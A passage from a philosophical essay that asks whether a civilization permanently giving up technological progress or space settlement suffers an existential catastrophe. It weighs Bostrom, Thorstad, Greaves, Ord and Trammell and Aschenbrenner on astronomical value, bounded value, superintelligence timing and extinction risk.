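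Digital minds raise the total much further. Bostrom uses an estimate that advanced computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over an average star's life of 5 billion years, that would be 5 × 10³⁴ life-years, more than the biological estimate gives for all planets combined. Bostrom's lower bound for all the reachable stars is 10⁵⁴ life-years.

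The philosopher David Thorstad objects that such figures describe how many people space could hold, not how many will live there. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he writes that most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then decline. If fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion future births, far fewer than 10¹⁶.

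Thorstad also allows for extinction. Suppose a civilization supports *N* lives per century and has the same chance *r* of dying out in each century. The expected number of future lives is then:

*N(1 − r)/r*

Thorstad's correction reduces Earth's expected future lives from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹², assuming a billion lives per century and a risk of 0.1 per cent per century. For a settled Milky Way, it reduces an estimate of 10³⁶ lives to 10²⁸. The Milky Way total is still about 10¹⁶ times Earth's, because the formula multiplies each carrying capacity by the same factor. The correction is therefore a strong objection to claims about the value of preventing extinction, but it does not show that an Earth-bound civilization keeps a larger share of what was possible.

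The time settlement takes is a more serious problem for Bostrom's comparison. Thorstad generously spreads the galaxy's population evenly over time, but slow colonists might need 100 million years to cross the galaxy. At an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent per century, their civilization would almost certainly die out long before finishing. It would need a risk below about one in 1.4 million per century to have even odds of lasting 100 million years. Bostrom thinks a mature civilization might be that safe, because it would have many independent colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. Someone who doubts this should also doubt that staying on Earth gives up an astronomical amount of value.

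### Linear and bounded value

Bostrom assumes for simplicity that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, no matter when people live them or whether those people exist yet. Value is then *linear*: it grows in proportion to the number of life-years. An Earth-bound future therefore has one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible life and the same fraction of the possible value.

Value might instead be *bounded*, so that each additional life-year adds less than the one before and the total never exceeds some maximum. A simple function of this kind is:

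*V(x) = x / (x + k)*

Here *x* is the number of good life-years, the maximum value is 1, and *k* is the number of life-years that gives half the maximum. A universe with 10³⁴ life-years gets practically the whole maximum for every *k* below. The value of the 10¹⁸ life-years on Earth varies greatly:

| *k* (life-years) | Time for a billion people to reach half the maximum | Value of the Earth-bound future |
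|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 million years | 99.9% of the maximum |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion years | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 100 billion years | about 1% |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ years | 0.00001% |

If *k* is 10¹⁵, people who stay on Earth lose a thousandth of the possible value, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's standard requires the loss of more than half, so staying would be a catastrophe only if *k* were larger than 10¹⁸. An opponent of expansion therefore has to argue both that value is bounded and that the bound is low enough for one planet to come close to it.

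No experiment can measure *k*, so we have to choose it by considering what it implies. With a low *k*, such as 10¹⁵, a disaster that ended civilization on Earth after half a billion years instead of a billion would destroy only about 0.1 per cent of the maximum value. People who cherish a long future on Earth may find this loss much more serious, which gives them a reason to prefer a higher *k*. But a higher *k* also means that staying on Earth would forfeit a larger share of the maximum value.

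In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if few do. On risk-neutral total utilitarianism, value is unbounded and linear in resources, since enough happy people can produce any amount of it. A summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, dismisses as very implausible views on which value grows faster than resources. Views on which value grows more slowly than resources but without limit are fussier and less plausible than bounded ones. This leaves linear and bounded views as the main candidates.

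They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, including many bounded ones. A bounded view can be fussy if its bound applies to the universe as a whole. If there are already a vast number of happy aliens, everything humanity might add lies on a small, nearly straight part of the curve, so twice as many people would add almost twice as much value. A contented Earth would again achieve only a tiny fraction of what *humanity* could contribute. An easygoing view would have to apply the bound to humanity's own contribution and explain why happiness elsewhere doesn't affect the value of that contribution.

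Value could also be lost because a good future may need many things at once. *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of a future as the product of many factors. If there were ten factors and a civilization scored 80 per cent on each, it would achieve only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the best possible value. A civilization that gave up science could therefore lose a great deal of value even if its population were no smaller. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between zero and one cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing. This omission is serious when comparing a safe Earth with a risky expansion, but it does not affect comparisons between two good futures.

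A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future 1/100,000 as valuable as the best feasible one need not be hollow or neutral.

### Four moral views and the test civilizations

The total view counts an outcome as better the greater the sum of well-being in it. The average view looks only at how well people live on average. Person-affecting views ask what an outcome does for people who exist or will exist anyway, and suffering-focused views give special weight to preventing suffering. Their likely judgments of the four test civilizations are:

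| Civilization | Total view | Average view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Almost everything lost | Probably a large loss | Large loss for present people | Suffering stays on Earth, but people have little power to relieve it |
| 2010 | Almost everything lost | Depends on how much better lives could become | Present people lose future cures | Suffering stays on Earth, and people can relieve some of it |
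| No-superintelligence | Depends on whether it allows digital minds | Probably a small loss | Small loss if medicine keeps advancing | The most dangerous of the four, because it settles space |
| Earth-only | Almost everything lost | Little or no loss | Little loss, unless people could live for billions of years | Probably the best of the four |

On the total view with linear value, even the Earth-only civilization cannot make up for its small size with better technology. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If people used all of it to run digital minds as efficiently as Bostrom assumes, those minds could live a total of about 5 × 10²⁴ life-years in a billion years. That is millions of times more than the farming civilization could have, but only about one part in 10²⁹ of the digital total for the reachable universe.

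The civilization that gives up superintelligence could reach the full biological estimate of 10³⁴ life-years if its engineers can build starships without superintelligent help. It might lose very little if it also allows digital minds of roughly human ability, but if it rejects all digital minds, it gets only one part in 10²⁰ of the larger estimate, which includes them. Whether its choice is an existential catastrophe could therefore depend on whether a digital copy of a human mind is conscious and has a life worth counting, which its founders may hardly have discussed.

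On the average view, a small civilization is as good as a large one if its people are equally happy, so the Earth-only civilization can do as well as any other. The farming civilization does badly because so many children would die, and the 2010 civilization may do badly if later technology would have given people much longer and richer lives. Few philosophers accept the average view, however, partly because it implies that adding a person with a wonderful life makes the world worse if everyone else is even happier. It also gives no reason to prefer a billion good years to a thousand equally good ones.

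On a strict person-affecting view, the trillions of people who might have lived around other stars lose nothing by never existing. The descendants of the farming civilization lose nothing either. If a generation gives up industry, different couples will meet and have children at different times, so within a few generations everyone will be a person who would not otherwise have been born, and the decision will not have made any of them worse off. Ord's comparison with an uneducated child fails on this view, because the child would have existed either way. But the same reasoning would excuse a generation that left its descendants a poisoned planet, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject the strict version.

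Bostrom argues that distant resources matter even on a person-affecting view, because people with repairable or digital bodies might have no natural limit to their lives. How long they could live would then depend on how much matter and energy they controlled. On this argument, staying on Earth could deprive people now alive of most of the life they might have had, as long as some of them survive until such technology exists. The loss would be smaller if they would tire of life after ten thousand years, or change so much that they were no longer the same people.

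On suffering-focused views, the Earth-only civilization has two advantages. It has the power to relieve suffering, and staying on Earth limits how far suffering can spread. This assumes that people do not create digital minds that suffer.

Some theories do not add up well-being. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, and the hope for a more just society. Bostrom concludes that an existential catastrophe would end or drastically curtail this project. But the Earth-only civilization could continue every part of it that Adams lists. The 2010 civilization would give up a good deal of science, and the farming civilization would give up more, though both would keep their art, philosophy and family traditions. Adams's view therefore gives a much stronger reason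 to continue inquiry than to settle other galaxies.

### The person-affecting case for building superintelligence

Bostrom used to write mainly about future generations, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) he asks only what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine becomes far more powerful.

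In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average if nobody builds a superintelligence. If someone builds one and it goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when:

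*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. More generally, let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* the quality of life. Launching is then better than never launching when:

*x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)*

The result depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, with no change in quality of life, people should accept a risk of at most 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

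The threshold also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom considers a 3 per cent discount rate, under which each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before. This alone lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to about 44 per cent. He also accounts for people valuing the first extra decades more than later ones, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

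These calculations compare launching now with never launching. In practice people can wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some will die in the meantime. If the initial risk is *p₀* and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is:

*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

or immediately, if this is not positive. For example, if the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, the best time is in about nine years, when it will be about 19 per cent. If it is only 20 per cent today, the best delay is about eight months.

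Never launching superintelligence is best only when the risk is high and research does little to reduce it. In the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, never launching is best at a 3 per cent discount rate if the risk is 50 per cent or more and research cannot reduce it. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by a thousandth each year, the best delay is 612 years. At present death rates, hardly anyone alive today would survive that long, so for present people the delay is practically the same as never launching.

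On the total view, if value is linear and includes future people, waiting a million years loses almost no value, while never going ahead may lose nearly all of it. On Bostrom's person-affecting model, however, a wait of a few centuries is already about as bad as a permanent ban. The person-affecting case against permanent relinquishment is therefore equally a case against a very long pause, and it gives no special importance to permanence, which is central to the concept of existential catastrophe.

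In Bostrom's models, the best plan is often to build a highly capable system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before the final step, because he expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have such a system to study. He also warns that a pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and its successors may then decide the same.

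### Replies to Bostrom's timing argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. Häggström cares about people who will live after him, and does not think most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for people who already exist. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because old people want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren while young people want faster progress for the sake of their grandparents.

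Häggström also thinks that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to a few companies risking everyone's life, but a weaker defence of never building superintelligence, because a permanent ban also affects people who did not agree to it, including those who might have survived without it.

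Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis considers only existing people, leaving the interests of future generations for later work, and that it does not by itself support any particular policy. On the total view, even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is usually far too high if waiting could reduce it, so the early launch dates in his paper do not apply on that view.

Another weakness, more important for the test civilizations, is that Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold assumes people without superintelligence will keep dying at roughly the present rate. But the no-superintelligence civilization advances in everything else, including medicine. If its doctors also achieved a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the threshold would fall to zero, unless superintelligence made life better in other ways. Bostrom recognizes that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait, though he thinks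 medical breakthroughs would take time to reach everyone. His argument is therefore strongest against the farming and 2010 civilizations, which give up future medicine, and has little force against a civilization that gives up only superintelligence.

### Loss of value, expected value and potential

A permanent relinquishment may count as an existential catastrophe under one definition and not another, even for people who agree about what is valuable. Greaves first considers defining the catastrophe by the value that humanity actually loses. She measures the value of humanity's future against a baseline in which everyone immediately and painlessly dies out. To apply this definition, we would have to know what would have happened without the relinquishment. If the farming civilization's ancestors would have destroyed themselves with engineered viruses within a century, they lost nothing by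 giving up industry.

Greaves sees a further problem with using actual results. Helping someone across the road might change who meets whom, and so lead by an unpredictable route to a worldwide dictatorship a century later. It would be strange to call the kind act itself an existential catastrophe. Defining the loss by *expected* value avoids this, because nobody could have foreseen the result. In a simplified form of her definition, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if:

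*E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]*

Here *E(now)* is the expected value of the future as things stand, *E(C)* is its expected value if the event occurs, and *E(X)* is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately. Greaves suggests 90 or 50 per cent for the large fraction *α*.

Suppose a civilization has a one-in-a-million chance of settling the reachable universe and will otherwise live out a billion years on Earth. If value is linear, its future has an expected value of about 10²⁸ life-years. A binding vow to stay on Earth reduces this to 10¹⁸, so the civilization loses all but one part in ten billion of that value. If value is bounded and *k* is 10¹⁵, it loses almost no value by making the same vow. If it already had no chance of leaving, it would lose nothing on either view.

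Greaves also distinguishes causing a loss from discovering one. If a survey showed that nobody on Earth, now or later, would ever want to leave, our estimate of the future's value might drop sharply, but the survey would not have done any damage. She therefore asks what would follow if an event happened, holding fixed everything the event does not cause. On this test, a vote to ban starships can be a catastrophe, unlike the discovery that people would have voted that way.

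Definitions of existential catastrophe based on potential depend on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, people who could still change their minds have lost no potential. Greaves rejects this meaning because it implies that even a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave potential intact. Potential could also mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. This would suit Belfield's suggestion that people who freely choose to stay on Earth may be using their potential rather than destroying it. Greaves rejects this meaning too, since many dictatorships are disasters because we do not expect anyone to act well. She concludes that the most sensible meaning of potential is expected value.

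Her objection is convincing for dictatorships, where most people cannot do what they think best, but less so for the test civilizations, where people can. Someone could reasonably distinguish between a future that people are prevented from choosing and one that they decline, even if both are equally unlikely to happen.

Never doing something may also not be an event. Greaves points out that founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is naturally an event, while nobody ever founding one is not. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "eucatastrophe" for an event that makes the expected value of the future much greater. They observe that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. If life never begins on a planet where it might have, they find it more natural to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a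 catastrophe lasting billions of years.

On this way of speaking, a people who never get around to leaving Earth have missed a great opportunity, while a people who destroy their launch sites and outlaw the science may have suffered a catastrophe. The distinction helps explain why "catastrophe" sounds wrong for a quiet life on Earth, but the loss is equally large in both cases because the same future is lost.

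### A gamble on expansion

The most troubling implication of linear value appears when a safe future on Earth competes with a risky attempt to expand. Suppose a civilization has to choose once and for all. It can stay on Earth and enjoy 10¹⁸ good life-years for certain, or make an attempt that leads to 10³⁴ life-years with probability *p* and otherwise kills everyone. The attempt has the higher expected value when:

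*p × 10³⁴ > 10¹⁸*

The break-even chance of success is therefore 10⁻¹⁶, about the chance of tossing 53 heads in a row. With the digital estimate, it is 10⁻³⁶. Under the bounded function, the break-even chance would be 50 per cent if *k* is 10¹⁸ and 99.9 per cent if *k* is 10¹⁵.

Critics consider this a refutation of the method, because a theory must be wrong somewhere if it implies that a billion contented people should accept almost certain death for a benefit they would almost certainly not get. Philosophers call such theories "fanatical" because they imply that any chance of a large enough benefit, however small, outweighs any certain good. In a less violent example from his 2013 paper, Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt extremely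 uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally.

One reply is that no civilization faces this choice, because a civilization could stay on Earth for now, make the technology safer, and expand later. Anyone who accepts the total view should therefore be very patient. Bostrom recommends maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which normally means reducing the danger before taking the step. He calls this a rule of thumb and notes that enormous values and very small probabilities raise unsolved problems. This answers the charge that his view encourages recklessness today. But the critics object to what the theory implies in an imagined case, and it still implies that a civilization with only one chance to expand should take it.

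Defenders can also argue that every alternative has strange implications. Suppose you would always exchange any chance of a good future for half that chance of a future with ten times as much good life. This seems reasonable, since each exchange makes the expected value five times larger. Sixteen such exchanges lead from a guaranteed 10¹⁸ life-years to one chance in 65,536 of 10³⁴. To refuse that final gamble, you must refuse at least one of the exchanges on the way, even though it looks much like the others. Most people would probably stop after two or three, when the chance of everyone dying reached 75 or 88 per cent. Stopping there is sensible, but it means giving up either the idea that ten times as many good lives are ten times as valuable or the idea that expected value is the right guide to risk.

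The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt at expansion loses at most the Earth-bound future. That is true if everyone dies, but failure might also fill the galaxy with suffering. If there is a one in a thousand chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the chance of success must also exceed one in a thousand for the attempt to be worthwhile, which is 10¹³ times the original threshold. Even on a linear view, people would need a fairly good idea of what expansion would lead to before giving up a safe future for it.

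Some people will be unsure whether value is linear or bounded and will want to give both views some weight. Take someone who is 99 per cent confident in the bounded function with *k* at 10¹⁵ and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the linear view. If they count the Earth-bound future as worth 1 on both views, success is worth 10¹⁶ on the linear view, and the gamble is worth taking even if the chance of success is as low as 10⁻¹⁴. If they instead count the best future as worth 1 on both views, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 98.9 per cent. Philosophers do not agree on how to choose between these two scales.

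## Whether a civilization that stopped would survive

The survival argument against relinquishment does not depend on the value of filling the galaxy. It has this form:

1. Natural disasters occasionally destroy species. Given enough time, one of them will destroy any civilization that cannot protect itself.
2. Protection takes advanced technology and, once the Sun becomes too hot, either a home elsewhere or engineering on the scale of a planet.
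3. A civilization that permanently gives these up will therefore die out much sooner than it had to.

Technology also creates dangers, however, so a civilization that carries on might die out even sooner.

### The natural rate of extinction

Adding up known hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes may miss some that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started instead from how long people have already survived. If natural causes have the same chance *μ* of ending the species every year, the probability of lasting *t* years is:

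*P = e^(−μt)*

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, and the same one-in-ten standard gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

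This calculation may be biased, because only a species that survived long enough to do science could make it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore modelled a species that has to pass some further step, such as acquiring language, before it can study its own past. If extinction were common, the few species that passed the step would mostly have done so quickly and would have short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In their model with a single chance step, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits. The limits fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

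The fossil record is also consistent with a low risk of natural extinction. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may occur every 17,000 years, but they need not wipe out humanity. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after one 74,000 years ago.

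All these figures are upper limits. Ord's own estimate of the natural risk, in *The Precipice*, is about 1 in 10,000 for the next century. If that risk stayed the same, a civilization without defences would last 10,000 centuries on average, or a million years. This is about as long as a typical mammal species survives, but only a thousandth of a billion-year future.

Extrapolating an estimate for one century to ten million centuries is speculative, and the true risk for a large farming population might be much lower. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit. The table therefore includes lower risks. If *M* is the mean survival time at a constant risk and *L* is the billion-year limit, a civilization survives an average of *M*(1 − *e*^(−*L/M*)) years.

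| Risk per century | Mean survival with no time limit | Chance of lasting a billion years | Average share of the billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 30 million years | Practically zero | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million years | 1 in 22,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 37% | 63% |

The second row is roughly what we would expect if every mass extinction in the fossil record would have killed all the farmers, and the third if only the five largest would have. Even on the third row, the farming civilization loses 90 per cent of its possible future on Earth. It would get at least half of its billion years on average only if the risk were below about one in six million per century, so the argument does not depend on Ord's exact figure.

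The argument gives almost no reason to reject a pause. At Ord's rate, a thousand-year pause carries about a 0.1 per cent chance that a natural catastrophe ends humanity. So Bostrom must have man-made dangers in mind when he doubts that civilization would survive that long.

### How the test civilizations would fare

The farming civilization could see some comets coming with hand-made telescopes, but could do nothing to prepare except store grain. The limits set by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply well to it because they don't assume any protection from modern technology.

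The 2010 civilization is much safer from asteroids. In September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect them by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes. The method did not need technology developed after 2010. NASA had already hit a comet with a probe in 2005, and astronomers had found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide by about 2010.

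Asteroids that could kill everyone are much larger than Dimorphos. One 5 kilometres wide has about 30,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if the density is similar, so deflecting it would take many more impacts, nuclear explosives or a very early start. Objects of this size hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and astronomers can track most of them long in advance. Comets from the outer Solar System are harder to defend against because astronomers may spot them only months before impact.

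A civilization whose technology stayed at the level of 2010 could not prevent the enormous lava eruptions that happen every 20 to 30 million years and that geologists have linked to mass extinctions. People could store food and build shelters, and some might survive an eruption, but the civilization would face dozens of them in a billion years.

The no-superintelligence civilization does not have this problem, because an asteroid or eruption that ruined one of its worlds would leave the others unharmed. Settling other worlds brings its own dangers, though. The Earth-only civilization can keep improving its technology, so it could find and deflect every threatening object and perhaps survive any eruption.

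The Sun is a different kind of threat because its effect is certain. It grows about 10 per cent brighter every billion years, and Bostrom expects Earth to overheat in a billion years or so. The Earth-only civilization could block a tenth of the sunlight with a sunshade in space larger than Canada. It could also move Earth about 5 per cent further from the Sun, which would offset a 10 per cent increase in brightness. In 2001 the astronomers Donald Korycansky, Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams described how to do this by steering a large asteroid or comet past Earth about once every 6,000 years to transfer orbital energy from Jupiter to Earth. An error could make the object hit Earth. If the plan worked, people might be able to stay for several billion years more, until the Sun swells into a red giant.

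None of this requires anyone to live in space, so a civilization that permanently refused to settle other worlds would not necessarily end early. If its people chose not to move the Earth, they would still have the full billion years their founders hoped for. The Sun's brightening therefore matters mainly to people who already wanted more than a billion years.

To have even odds of lasting the billion years, the Earth-only civilization would need a total risk below about one in 14 million per century. It could hardly be confident that its risk was that low. Bostrom observes that when the estimated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be much larger than the estimate itself.

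### Dangers from staying and dangers from moving on

Nature is probably a smaller threat to any civilization with modern weapons than the weapons themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest limit for the annual risk from all natural causes combined.

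Stopping would reduce some man-made risks but not others. *State risk* continues for as long as a situation lasts. Countries with nuclear arsenals, for example, run some risk of war every year. *Transition risk* comes from passing to a new situation, as when engineers switch on a new kind of machine for the first time. A civilization that stops avoids all later transition risk but keeps the state risk of the level where it stopped.

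The farming civilization's man-made state risk is close to zero because it has neither missiles nor laboratories. The 2010 civilization knows how to build both. Its people are content and at peace, so they may have dismantled their weapons, but somebody could rebuild them in any century.

### A model in which stopping is fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, asked how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that a man-made existential catastrophe ever happens. In their simplest model, the level of technology *A* alone determines the risk per year, *δ(A)*. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is:

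*S = e^(−X)*, where *X = ∫ δ(A) dt*

*X* adds up the risk over all future time. If technology stops at a level where the risk is above zero, *X* grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would end in disaster. If technology instead advances faster along the same path, people spend less time at each dangerous level, so *X* either falls or remains infinite.

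This model gives no reason to expect that the risk will ever fall. A second one adds a choice about safety:

*C = Ax*

*δ = δ̄A^α x^β*

Here *C* is what people consume, *A* is the most they could consume, and *x* is the fraction that they do. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The constant *δ̄* sets the overall scale of the risk. New technology raises the risk if *x* stays the same, because *α* is positive. However, replacing *x* with *C/A* gives:

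*δ = δ̄C^β / A^(β − α)*

If *β* is greater than *α*, a society can make the risk fall by keeping its consumption steady and spending everything it gains from new technology on safety. Whether this is worth doing depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. When *γ* is greater than 1, a rich society gains so little from further consumption that it spends more and more on safety. The risk then follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, and it falls fast enough to keep *X* finite. When *γ* is 1 or less, the risk does not fall fast enough and a catastrophe is still certain.

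In their numerical example, *γ* is 1.5 and the present risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If the same society stopped today, its chance of survival would fall below 65 per cent after about 430 years, and it would last 1,000 years on average. On these numbers, the 2010 civilization would face far more danger from itself than from nature.

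The claim that stopping makes catastrophe certain is weaker than it sounds, because any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain over infinite time. People who stay on Earth have about a billion years, so the size of that risk matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a society that stagnates at a low level of technology may have an extremely low risk and a very long life expectancy, so their model is no reason to think that the farming civilization would destroy itself.

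For the 2010 civilization, the figure of 0.1 per cent a year may be much too high. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and the same from climate change. At that combined rate of about 1 in 500 per century, the 2010 civilization would last 50,000 years on average. Most of the rest of Ord's total of one in six comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which depend largely on abilities that people did not yet have in 2010. A world that never developed those abilities would avoid much of that risk.

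Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider pure transition risk, in which danger comes only from developing new technologies. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette, where each new technology is another pull of the trigger. Developing the same technologies faster does not change the total risk, but stopping early reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that complete stagnation is the safest path in this case.

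According to an online account of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, even a short stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) compare the risk from existing technology with the risk from developing new technology, called transition risk. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes their statement that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks", and their observation that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments. So a civilization that stops just before a very dangerous invention may be wiser than one that slows down a little and then builds it anyway.

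The result that faster growth brings safety sooner also depends on governments choosing nearly the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad enough policy could overturn it, and that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. The test civilizations might govern themselves well enough to meet this condition. But if they can use dangerous new technologies safely, they can probably keep their old ones safe too, so stopping would also be less dangerous for them.

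### Whether progress leads to safety

Progress might also bring humanity's end nearer. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines moving all of science, technology and culture forward by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun overheats Earth, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the higher quality of the final years. But if humanity ends because it invents something fatal, the invention also arrives a year earlier, so people lose the year at today's quality without gaining one at the end.

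Ord doubts that progress might lengthen humanity's future by protecting it from natural disasters, because there is little natural risk to remove and progress seems to be adding larger risks of its own. His argument is good for the next few centuries but less convincing over a billion years, when even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century makes disaster nearly certain. Ord limits his conclusion to the speed of progress, and says that it does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis.

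Many people who think present risk is high also believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon give way to lasting safety. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what follows if the danger does not pass. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive only four more centuries. Even if the danger does pass, it has to do so soon for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. At the same risk, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64 per cent, but it is about 11 per cent for ten centuries and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

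Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety inconclusive. New technologies made the present dangerous, and future ones will be more powerful. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by enough. For instance, if all countries acted as one, they would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as the largest countries do now. They might then care up to twenty times as much about existential risk, but Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that. Like Ord, Thorstad doubts that settling nearby planets would help much.

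Thorstad also criticized Aschenbrenner's earlier model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology itself. The 2024 model makes risk depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it avoids this criticism. Thorstad's doubt about policy remains, since every country would like others to pay for the world's safety and elections reward quick results. Safety technology can also be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection.

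If Thorstad is right, moving on may be more dangerous than stopping. Suppose the 2010 civilization has a risk of 1 in 500 per century and can expect about 50,000 years. If it moves on, it can expect only about five more centuries if it permanently faces Ord's risk of 1 in 6 per century, but the whole billion years if it reaches lasting safety. Measured by expected years, moving on is better if the chance of reaching safety is greater than about 1 in 20,000.

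But if the same people care only about the next 10,000 years, they can expect about 9,100 of them by stopping. Moving on is then better only if they have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching safety. Ord's estimate implies a lower chance, since he puts the risk for this century alone at one in six. In this case, the survival argument assumes that people should risk a fairly safe 10,000 years for a small chance of a billion, though it does not assume that expansion is good. The farming civilization faces the same question, because its ancestors would also have had to get through the dangerous period to gain any protection from nature.

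### Predictions about a future without AI

Some people expect a civilization without advanced AI to end badly much sooner. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that either people work out how to make AGI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". Taken literally, this is a poor argument, because an asteroid that could kill everyone may not come for millions of years, and engineers can learn to deflect one without AGI. Altman's remark applies to the farming civilization, but not to one that gives up only superintelligence.

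In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent. Without AI, he put the chance that people would end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50 per cent. He worried about biological weapons, economic stagnation, falling birth rates, and increasingly authoritarian and incompetent institutions. He expected most of these problems to take generations to become severe, and thought that new technology would normally change the situation before then. A ban on the most powerful technologies would remove that way out. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses might help.

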